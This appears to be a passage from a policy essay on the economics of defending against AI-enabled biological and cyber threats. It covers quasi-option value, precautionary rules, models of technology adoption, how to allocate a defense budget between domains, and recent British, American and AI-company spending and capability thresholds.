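Experiments that cost far less than the plans themselves could settle much of the disagreement about pandemics. Esvelt proposed installing far-UVC lamps at all of an organization's sites, switching them on at a random half, and testing everyone for infections over a year. Long-haul ships would be the best places to start because their crews rarely meet anyone else. The result would replace Buterin's guess of a fourfold cut with a measured figure, at least for one method of cleaning the air.

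A health agency could also choose a few thousand essential workers at random, without warning, and see how many had a working respirator within 24 hours. It could then check how well the respirators fit and how many people were still wearing them properly after two weeks. Researchers could test Snyder-Beattie's standard for buildings just as easily by giving a guidebook to a randomly chosen group, waiting two weeks, and measuring how many particles still got into their buildings. Repeating these drills every few years, even when there is little concern about pandemics, would show whether a prepared country had stayed prepared.

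The dispute with Kokotajlo is harder to test because it concerns AI systems that don't exist yet. Kokotajlo asked Buterin to write his own version of *AI 2027*, including who builds the defenses and when, and predicted that Buterin would struggle with the details. Writing that scenario could expose a missing step, though it couldn't settle the question. Davidson's comparison could begin now. Researchers would ask each new model and biosecurity experts for their best defensive projects, and record any good idea that the models consistently left out.

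## What irreversibility is worth in economic theory

Governments have to buy masks and filters before anyone knows how dangerous the next pathogen will be, and AI developers have to decide whether to publish a model before anyone knows everything people could do with it. By the time they learn more, the choice may be impossible to undo. Quasi-option value is the extra value of keeping a choice open when better information will come later.

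The idea comes from Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop wild land. A government that builds can't get the wilderness back, but one that waits can still build later, and in the meantime scientists might discover a valuable species there. *Quasi-Option Value* (Graham-Tomasi, 1993) points out that the mere prospect of better research favors conservation, even though the research might show that the land is worth less than people thought.

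### Publishing now or waiting a year

Nobody can recall published model weights, so publishing them is like building on wild land. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer gains 1 unit of benefit in the first year by publishing a model now. After that, there is an 80% chance that the model proves harmless and brings 2 more units, and a 20% chance that it helps people build weapons and does 10 units of harm. Testers will find out which is true by the end of the year, whether or not the developer publishes.

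| Choice | Harmless model (80%) | Dangerous model (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 − 10 = −9 | 0.6 |
| Wait, then publish without learning anything | 2 | −10 | −0.4 |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the testers, then decide | 2 | 0 | 1.6 |

An analyst who forgets about the testers compares 0.6 with the best alternative, zero, and recommends publishing. Including them changes the recommendation to waiting, because the developer can then avoid the bad case.

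Quasi-option value is the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without learning, which here is 1.6 − 0 = 1.6. It acts as a tax on the irreversible choice. If the forgetful analyst subtracts it from 0.6, the value of publishing, the result is −1, and waiting becomes the right choice.

The economist Michael Hanemann later defined quasi-option value as the value of information to someone who has not yet acted. Fisher and Hanemann (1989) prove in *Option Value* that this is never smaller than the information's overall value, and it can be larger. The developer would publish and expect 0.6 without the testers, but would wait and expect 1.6 with them, so their work adds only 1 overall.

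Irreversibility raises the immediate benefit needed to justify acting now, but it doesn't rule out acting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) give a formula for this threshold in *Quasi-Option Value*. Acting now is better only if the immediate benefit exceeds the probability of the bad case times the harm it would do. In the example, that is 20% × 10, or 2 units, so publishing now is better if the first year would bring more than 2. The later benefit of a harmless model doesn't affect the choice, because a developer who waits gets it too.

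The immediate gain needed to justify an irreversible choice can be fairly small. Fisher and Hanemann's 1989 illustration compares developing land in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, with preserving a perennial wild relative of corn that researchers found there, for use in breeding. The expected future benefits were about $3.1 billion from development and $0.8 billion from preservation, and quasi-option value came to $0.33 billion. Developing at once would make sense only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than $0.33 billion. Most of these numbers are assumptions, but the example shows that quasi-option value may change the decision only when the immediate gains are modest.

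### Conditions and exceptions

The result depends on irreversibility. If the developer could withdraw the model at the end of the year and avoid all the harm, publishing now would be worth 1 + 1.6 = 2.6, and waiting would only waste a year. The result doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, since the example uses plain averages.

The information also has to be good enough to justify waiting. Suppose the testers catch a dangerous model with probability a and never raise a false alarm. If a is high enough that the developer would publish after a clean test, waiting is worth 1.6 − 2 × (1 − a). When a is 50%, this equals 0.6, the same as publishing now. Testers who catch fewer than half of dangerous models therefore give this developer no reason to wait.

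Arrow and Fisher also assumed that information arrives whether or not anyone acts. Fisher and Hanemann accept that this is sometimes false. For example, an oil company may have to drill to find out how much oil lies under the seabed. When information comes only from acting, the case for some action is stronger. But Fisher and Hanemann think people can usually study environmental harm without causing it.

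A small trial can be a compromise if harm grows in proportion to use. Suppose the developer gives the model to a tenth of its users for a year and learns whether it is dangerous. The trial brings 0.1 now, then either 2 with 80% probability or a harm of 1 with 20% probability, for an average of 1.5. But if a single user could start a pandemic, the harm would still be 10, and the average would fall to −0.3. Small trials therefore work badly for attacks that spread by themselves.

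Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, found that the prospect of learning doesn't always favor caution. It favors caution when the choice is all or nothing and the action fixes the future completely, and also in his example of a planner who decides how much farmland to pave.

Saving money is different because the prospect of learning more about returns can make people save more or less. Money they spend this year isn't available to invest next year, when they will know more, which is a reason to save more now. But better information also raises the expected payoff on whatever they save, so they can afford to spend more. In Epstein's model, the outcome depends on relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The prospect of learning makes people save more if relative risk aversion is below 1 and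 less if it is above 1.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, studied a case closer to pollution, in which people use a product now and learn later how harmful their total exposure is. For the most common type of utility function, the prospect of better science reduces early use only if relative risk aversion is between 0 and 1. Economists often assume a value above 1, in which case the prospect of learning favors using more now, because society expects to adjust once the evidence arrives.

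Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, replied that conditions like this one are sufficient but not necessary, and that the real exceptions are special cases. But the later paper *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the effect fails when people strongly resist shifting consumption from one period to another.

Publishing model weights is close to an all-or-nothing choice, so the exceptions matter little for that decision. They matter more for decisions of degree, such as how many laboratories should be allowed to do risky research on viruses this year. A government can't justify cutting that number merely by pointing out that it will know more next year.

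### Precaution can be irreversible too

Robert Pindyck, an economist who studies investment, pointed out in 2000 that environmental policy involves two kinds of irreversibility. Pollution may do permanent damage, which favors acting early. But a power company that installs pollution controls can't get its money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which favors waiting.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value is formally equivalent to a company's option to postpone building a factory, which Pindyck and Avinash Dixit had analyzed.

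Suppose a safeguard costs 2 units and has no other use. There is a 30% chance that the danger it addresses is real, in which case an unprotected country would suffer 10 units of harm. Building now is better than never building, which would lead to an average loss of 3 units. If researchers will know by next year whether the danger is real, though, the government does better to wait and build only if necessary, for an average cost of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 units.

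This assumes that the danger can't strike during the wait. Let x be the chance that a real danger strikes before the government can build. Waiting then costs

0.3 × [10x + 2 × (1 − x)]

This is less than 2 as long as x is below about 58%. If the harm is 1,000 instead of 10, waiting is cheaper only if x is below about 0.5%. A company that might suffer a recoverable computer intrusion can often reasonably delay an expensive safeguard, but the same delay would be reckless if the harm were a hundred times larger and could occur next month.

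Waiting to spend money is valuable only if the money cannot be recovered afterward. A government that buys reusable respirators or air filters early loses little if the danger arrives late or never. A developer that postpones publishing a model can still publish it later, and loses only the benefits of having it public in the meantime. These precautions are much easier to justify early than a single-purpose defense that would be worthless if the threat never appeared.

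### Losses without a limit

The harms discussed so far have all been finite. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Martin Weitzman considers harms that nobody can put an upper limit on. His dismal theorem gives conditions under which one more guaranteed unit of future consumption has infinite expected value, so society should be willing to give up almost everything today to provide it.

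The theorem requires the value of extra consumption to rise without limit as people approach total poverty. It also requires a probability distribution with a "fat tail", meaning that the chance of worse outcomes falls slowly compared with how bad they are. Weitzman argued that fat tails are natural for unprecedented disasters, because people have too little data to rule out extreme outcomes.

As a simplified example, suppose relative risk aversion is 2, so an extra unit of consumption is worth four times as much to people whose consumption has halved, and 16 times as much after a second halving. If each further halving is one-fifth as likely as the one before, the average value of an extra unit in the future is four times its value today. If it is instead one-third as likely, every halving adds more to the average than the last, and the average is infinite.

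Most critics attack the assumption that consumption can fall without limit. In the one-third case, the average is about 45 times today's value if consumption can halve at most ten times, and about 840 times if it can halve at most 20 times. Almost all of that increase comes from outcomes with a combined chance of about 1 in 177,000, in which people live on less than a thousandth of today's consumption, too little for anyone to survive.

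William Nordhaus, who pioneered economic models of climate change, replied that Weitzman's theorem holds only under special conditions. He added that it would imply society should pay almost anything to remove a tiny chance of extinction, whereas people accept small risks of death all the time. Pindyck added in 2011 that once the value of extra consumption has an upper limit, a thin-tailed distribution can justify as much spending on prevention as a fat-tailed one. Weitzman had acknowledged that a limit makes the amount worth spending finite, but he was more troubled that this amount then depends heavily on where the limit is, and that nobody has good evidence about that.

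### The rule of avoiding ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, prefer a rule that doesn't weigh costs against benefits. Under their rule, people shouldn't take an action with a suspected risk of severe harm to the public everywhere without near-certainty that it is safe, and its supporters have to provide the proof. Similarly, a gambler who can't recover from bankruptcy shouldn't keep making bets with a small chance of it, however good the average return.

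Taleb and colleagues confine the rule to harms that could spread through the whole system, so that fear doesn't stop everything. They applied it to genetically modified crops but not to nuclear power plants, because they judged that a reactor accident does local damage. Under this rule, normal cost-benefit analysis would apply to ordinary ransomware but not to an engineered virus.

The argument is sound as a warning about repeated risks, but the rule gives poor advice when doing nothing can also lead to ruin. Suppose the world already faces a 0.5% yearly chance of permanent catastrophe, and a new technology would cut this to 0.2% but add a 0.1% risk of its own. Over 100 years, the chance of catastrophe is about 39% without the technology and 26% with it. A rule that forbids anything with a suspected risk of ruin would block the technology and leave the chance at 39%.

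Sunstein made this objection to strong forms of the precautionary principle generally. Regulation and inaction both create risks, so a principle that forbids risk forbids every option. He thinks people find the principle helpful only because they notice some dangers and overlook others. In AI defense, for example, withholding a model may keep it from attackers, but defenders may need it too, as Hugging Face found when the safety filters on commercial models blocked its investigation.

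Sunstein is more sympathetic to a principle limited to irreversible harm. On one reading, such a principle means paying for precautions that keep options open, which connects it to Arrow and Fisher. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent* defends the broader principle by rejecting some premises of the philosopher Martin Peterson's well-known argument that it can't serve as a coherent rule for choosing actions. Even if the principle is coherent, it can be misused. Gollier and Treich warn in *Precautionary principle* that interest groups can exploit a lack of scientific evidence, for instance to protect their industries from foreign competition.

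### How fast to adopt a dangerous technology

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies some of these ideas to AI and other technologies that could transform the economy. It models an economy in which each industry can use an old technology or a more productive new one that improves faster. Nobody in the model knows whether the new technology can cause a disaster. If it can, the disaster arrives at a constant yearly rate. Industries can switch back to the old technology freely before a disaster, but some may be unable to afterward.

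The condition for adoption in Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) amounts to a simple comparison. An industry should use the new technology if

G > μ × λ × η × D

G is the extra output this year, μ is the probability that the technology can cause a disaster at all, and λ is the yearly rate of disaster if it can. η is the chance that the industry can't switch back, and D is the total loss if it can't. If switching back is always possible, η is zero and the industry should adopt at once.

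Suppose, using invented numbers, that G is 10, μ is 20%, λ is 10% and η is 50%. The product of the three probabilities is 1%, so the industry should adopt only if D is below 1,000. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is dangerous. After ten such years, μ falls to about 8%, and industries with a D of up to about 2,400 should adopt. Adoption should therefore be gradual, starting with the industries where a disaster would do least harm and typically speeding up over time.

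This learning works only if disasters would come fairly soon. If λ were 1% instead of 10%, ten safe years would lower μ only from 20% to about 18%.

Surprisingly, faster progress can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, because they assume that a more productive technology does more damage when it goes wrong. At a discount rate of 5%, damage that starts at 20 a year has a present value of 500 if it grows by 1% a year and 1,000 if it grows by 3%. The faster growth doubles D without changing what the industry gains today.

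Companies will adopt a technology too quickly if they don't bear all the damage it causes. Acemoglu and Lensman's example is AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A tax on the technology helps, but a single rate generally isn't enough because the potential harm differs between industries. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* describes their preferred policy as a tax combined with restrictions on particular industries.

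Their main model assumes that people learn by waiting. Gans (2024) challenges this with a model in which regulators learn about harms from actual use. This generally favors faster adoption, especially if people can reverse it, because problems appear sooner and regulators can respond. The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about where information comes from. Gans's assumption fits chatbots that give bad medical advice better than it fits AI that helps design a pathogen, because the first serious misuse of such an AI could itself be the disaster.

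In the simplest example in Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. People should keep using it until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the risk, which is 10. Jones sets this value at 6 initially. If relative risk aversion is 1, people should use the AI for about 40 years and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If it is 2, they should stop after four or five years, at a risk of about 4%. The two cases differ only in how much people value becoming richer when they are already rich.

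### Disagreements about facts and about tiny chances

Several of these disputes are about facts that researchers could investigate. Whether to delay releasing a model depends on how many of its dangers testers can find beforehand and on whether the rest show up gradually or all at once. Researchers could compare the problems testers reported before a release with those users found afterward. Whether to delay a safeguard depends on how much of its cost is recoverable and how soon the harm could occur. The value of η depends on how easily a hospital or a power company could go back to working without AI, which either could test by doing so for a day.

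Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same probabilities. Nordhaus and Weitzman differed partly over how much weight policy should give outcomes that are extremely unlikely and almost unimaginably bad. Taleb and colleagues go further and refuse to trade any serious risk of ruin for ordinary benefits. Jones's two answers differ only in how they assume people value consumption.

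If regulators ignore any probability below a cutoff, such as 1 in 100,000, as some people would, their decisions depend on how they divide up the risk. Suppose 100 laboratories each have a 1 in a million chance of causing a catastrophe, and the risks are independent. The combined chance is about 1 in 10,000, so a regulator who assessed each laboratory separately would ignore a risk that they would act on if they assessed the whole industry.

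Taking AI risk seriously doesn't require resolving this if the probabilities aren't tiny. Quartz cites a 2022 survey of AI experts whose median estimate of an existential disaster was 10%. The case of engineered pandemics is less clear. If one in a hundred of the outbreaks that forecasters gave a 0.2% chance in 2028 led to extinction, the yearly chance of extinction would be 1 in 50,000. That is small enough for people to disagree about how to treat it. But with about eight billion people alive, it equals an average of 160,000 deaths a year, which would justify a great deal of spending on prevention without relying on a dismal theorem or a ban on every risk of ruin.

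## How to divide defensive spending among domains

A government that accepts the case for spending heavily against engineered pandemics still has to protect hospitals from ransomware, and its budget is limited. The usual economic rule is to spend each additional dollar where it reduces expected loss the most.

In an invented example, domain A resembles ransomware, with 100 attacks a year, of which 20% succeed and cause $50 million in losses each, for an expected loss of $1 billion a year. Domain B resembles an engineered pandemic, with one attempt a year, a 0.1% chance of success and a loss of $50 trillion if it succeeds, for an expected loss of $50 billion a year. If the same spending would halve the success rate in either domain, it would reduce the expected annual loss by $0.5 billion in A and $25 billion in B.

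### A 50-fold margin

B comes out ahead by a factor of 50, but errors in the estimates could reverse the ranking. A ranks higher if the chance of a successful attack in B is below 1 in 50,000, if the program in B cuts the success rate by less than 1% instead of by half, or if that program costs more than 50 times as much as the one in A. Smaller errors can also combine. If the chance is a fifth of the estimate, the program is a fifth as effective, and it costs twice as much, the two domains tie.

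Errors of that size are plausible. When forecasters estimated the yearly chance of a major outbreak caused by humans, the middle half of their first answers covered a 200-fold range. There is also little concrete evidence on how well most societal resilience measures work against harms from AI, according to Bengio and colleagues.

A real budget pays for many programs, and each one tends to achieve less than the one before. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a company where each extra dollar spent on security reduces hacking losses by less than the last. The best level of spending rises with the square root of what is at stake, and it is zero if the first dollar would save less than a dollar. *Optimizing Preventive and Reactive Defense Resource Allocation with Uncertain Sensor Signals* (2025) reaches a similar square-root rule for dividing a recovery budget among many targets.

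To apply this to the two domains, let L be a domain's expected loss without new spending, x the new spending, and c the amount that would cut the loss in half. The remaining loss is

L × c ÷ (c + x)

If c is the same in both domains, the last dollar saves equally in each when

(c + x_B) ÷ (c + x_A) = √(L_B ÷ L_A)

The table divides a yearly budget of $100 million, assuming that c is $10 million.

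| Chance that B's yearly attempt succeeds | Spending on A | Spending on B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $5 million | $95 million |
| 0.01% | $27 million | $73 million |
| 0.002% (1 in 50,000) | $50 million | $50 million |
| 0.0001% (1 in a million) | $88 million | $12 million |

The split in spending changes much less than the estimate of B's chance does. Even if that chance is a thousand times lower than the planner thought, B still gets some of the money, because the first few million dollars do the most good. But at the 0.1% estimate, A would get nothing from a budget under about $60 million.

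These figures don't yet adjust for irreversibility. The world produces over $100 trillion a year, so a one-time loss of $50 trillion would be enormous but could be temporary. If the attack instead removed $50 trillion from every later year, the total loss at a 2% discount rate would be 50 times as large, and the ranking would flip only if the chance of the attack were below 1 in 2.5 million. At a 5% rate, the threshold would be 1 in a million. Adding a premium for permanence after counting those later years would count the same harm twice. Quasi-option value is separate and applies only when a choice can wait for better information.

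The size of the loss also affects how complete a defense is worth buying. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) considers a defender who can pay to find software flaws faster or to repair them faster. The attacker gives up once the product of the two rates reaches a threshold, θ. If the defender needs to find flaws faster to reach θ, stopping the attacks entirely is worthwhile when raising the finding rate by one unit costs no more than L ÷ 2θ, where L is the loss from an attack. Above that price, the defender may do better to improve both rates and accept some risk. Doubling the loss doubles the price worth paying, which supports tolerating some attacks in a recoverable domain and paying to stop them all where the loss is huge. This argument doesn't apply to attackers who ignore costs.

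### Spending that spills over

The simple rule doesn't account for attackers moving between domains, as in the deflection that Nagaraj and Lee describe. If better defenses in A pushed one extra group per century into attempting attacks in B, B's expected loss would rise by $0.5 billion a year, canceling the saving in A. Deflection matters mainly for groups that want destruction.

Other measures help in several domains at once. Bengio and colleagues list outside audits before an AI system's release, designs that let people take over when it fails, and insurance that rewards investment in safety. A program that cut losses by 10% in A and 1% in B would save $0.6 billion a year, more than it would save by halving the losses in A.

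The value of a defensive measure can also depend on which measures others have bought. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights still ran late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work.

Defensive research can also help attackers. A tool that finds software flaws works for anyone who has it, and a study that Bengio and colleagues cite suggests that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Suppose a research project would halve B's 0.1% chance of success if the research stayed secret, but raise it to 0.5% if the research leaked. The project does more harm than good if the chance of a leak is above 1 in 9.

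Finally, people underspend on preventing losses that fall on everyone. A country that would bear all of the losses in A but only 3% of those in B would value the program in B at $0.75 billion a year, compared with $0.5 billion for the one in A. A company that would bear a thousandth of B's losses would value the program at $25 million a year. Bengio and colleagues make the same point about AI developers, who bear only part of the harm they risk causing. Governments can correct for this with tax credits, liability rules or promises to buy products that have not yet been developed.

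### Different kinds of recovery

Bengio and colleagues sort resilience measures by whether they help a society resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it or adapt afterward. Their examples for biology (where they include chemical attacks) and for computer networks look parallel:

| Function | Biological and chemical attacks | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Resist | Screening DNA orders and the customers who place them | Two-factor logins, regular checks for weaknesses |
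| Absorb | Early detection, contact tracing, quarantine | Divided networks, automatic shutdown, backup systems |
| Recover | Stockpiles of vaccines, antibiotics and equipment | Restoring data from offline backups |
| Adapt | Stronger international rules | Incentives for better security, incident reporting |

The main difference between the domains is how much recovery can restore, which the "recover" row doesn't show. An offline backup restores lost files, while a vaccine stockpile protects only people who are still alive. In biology, spending therefore reduces permanent loss most when it goes to the first two rows and to stockpiles large enough to use early.

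### Britain's new money

The British government's 2026 Budget put new money into both biosecurity and cyber defense, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. Biosecurity gets £165 million, of which £100 million is for an AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures. Cyber defense gets £60 million for a National Cyber Shield run partly by AI agents and £70 million for a center that looks for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, gets another £120 million.

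Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports £154 million for cyber defenses, which may include those two projects, and another £40 million for a unit to investigate AI agents that go rogue.

Biology and cyber therefore get roughly equal amounts of new money. This is far from the 95-to-5 split in the example, but the two are only loosely comparable because the new money adds to existing budgets, and companies pay for much of their own cyber defense while few would pay to stop a pandemic.

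According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the country will get AI's economic benefits only if its infrastructure, public services and businesses can withstand cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats. The government's reason supports funding both cyber and biological defense, but it doesn't settle how to divide the money between them either.

How the biology money is spent matters more than the amount. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) includes prevention in the lab's mission, but the lab's first projects are earlier detection and faster development of vaccines and treatments. Both are responses to a release, whereas the rule for irreversible losses favors preventing one.

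Some prevention, such as screening orders for genetic material, would probably be cheap. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, notes in a brief on biological misuse that no law requires suppliers to screen orders, so some don't.

### Cuts and rehiring in the United States

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main US cyber defense agency for civilian systems, lost about a third of its staff in 2025. MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats* reports that the administration's fiscal 2027 budget proposal would cut another $385 million and about 867 jobs. ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’* puts the cut at around $700 million.

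But the White House is rebuilding CISA. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*, CISA has added more than 200 people to critical roles and expects over 400 more within months. In June 2026, the homeland security secretary said CISA probably needed to hire 600 people, which could take a year.

Michael LoSapio, the nominee to run CISA, told senators that "I don't necessarily believe more money means more security". The spending rule is consistent with his view, since it counts the losses a program prevents, not its cost. But one senator objected that the planned cuts would hit the programs that warn utilities and state governments about threats. Earlier in the year, CISA had found a threat to water systems and briefed states about it. Such warnings cost little, and each can prevent many losses.

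Pandemic preparedness funding is similarly mixed. *House bill puts $48.8 billion toward biomedical research* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes a fiscal 2027 bill, approved by a House committee in June 2026, that would raise spending on the national stockpile and on Project BioShield, which pays for medical countermeasures. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would get $184 million more for readiness but $1 billion less overall. The Hospital Preparedness Program would lose about 77% of its funding, since EIN Presswire's *Appropriations bill for FY 2027 advanced by House committee* reports a cut of $237 million that would leave it with $70 million.

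The bill would shift money from hospitals to stockpiles. Stockpiled drugs and vaccines work only against the diseases they were made for, while trained staff and spare beds help in almost any emergency, including a ransomware attack on another hospital. A planner worried about an engineered virus that isn't on any threat list would probably want to move money the other way, or spend it on masks.

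### What AI companies fund and where they draw lines

AI companies now fund defense in both domains. In September 2026, OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidized access to its cyber tools, training and support, initially for American water utilities, grid operators, local governments, community banks and nonprofits, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*.

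For biology, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a program that gives vetted developers and US government partners access to a specialized model. OpenAI has also promised the British lab £100 million in computing power and model credits, and Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support.

OpenAI's cyber commitment is several times as large as its contribution to the British lab. The gap partly reflects the number of potential customers, since thousands of utilities could use a tool that finds software flaws, while far fewer laboratories are developing defenses against pathogens. The split is still the reverse of the one recommended in the example.

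All of this is small compared with the industry's other spending. Bengio and colleagues count $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024. Their list of recent commitments to resilience includes $50 million from OpenAI, $10 million from Anthropic and a $2 million fund that OpenAI shares with Microsoft, which together equal about 0.2% of that investment. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion in total and lists AI resilience as one of its three priority programs, but part of the money is for health research.

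Developers also divide their safety effort by setting capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it could significantly help a more capable team create novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 did. Anthropic's 2025 policy set no formal threshold for hacking but listed it as an ability to keep studying.

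OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework uses the same two levels, High and Critical, in both domains. A model reaches Critical in cyber if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models at High, and also during development for models at Critical. The framework treats a harm as severe if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

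One of OpenAI's tests for tracking a danger is whether the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, so irreversibility affects which dangers it tracks but not how strict the safeguards are. In how it treated biology and hacking, Anthropic's 2025 approach was closer to the spending rule, because it set formal thresholds for biological weapons, where a loss is most likely to be permanent, and none for hacking. OpenAI's approach is also well justified, since a model that can break into nearly anything could steal model weights or dangerous biological data.

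### The case for frequent harms

There are good reasons not to let rare, permanent losses dominate the budget. Domain A's victims lose $1 billion every year, while the $25 billion saving in B is an average over many possible futures. Over 50 years, the program in B lowers the chance of a disaster from about 4.9% to 2.5%, so there is almost a 98% chance that it changes nothing. The program in A saves about $25 billion over the same period.

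Programs against frequent harms are also easier to check. If the success rate in A fell from 20% to 10%, officials would see about ten fewer successful attacks in the first year, and within a few years they could drop a program that wasn't working. In B, the record of attacks wouldn't show a difference for centuries. Without that feedback, money can keep going to programs that do nothing, and people can justify larger budgets by imagining worse disasters. Drills and test orders can check parts of a pandemic defense, but they can't measure how likely the disaster is.

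Dollar totals also don't show who bears the losses. A ransomware attack on a small town's only hospital can kill patients and put the hospital out of business, even though society as a whole recovers. A planner could give more weight to poorer people's losses, but would have to multiply A's losses by 50 to close the gap. Pandemics also harm poor people severely. Unequal losses are therefore a better reason to check whom each program protects than to favor one domain.

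Frequent attacks can wear down the staff, savings and public trust that a society would need after a worse one. Reducing the harm from frequent attacks can therefore also reduce the harm from a worse one.

These arguments support a guaranteed minimum for frequent harms more than they support reversing the ranking. Suppose the planner gives A $20 million of the $100 million instead of $5 million. If B's chance of success is 0.1%, this adds about $0.46 billion a year to the total expected loss. If the chance is 0.01%, it saves about $0.25 billion a year. On expected losses alone, the minimum is worth having only if the planner thinks the chance is nearly twice as likely to be 0.01% as 0.1%. A planner who also cares about certainty, feedback and fairness could accept the minimum on weaker evidence.
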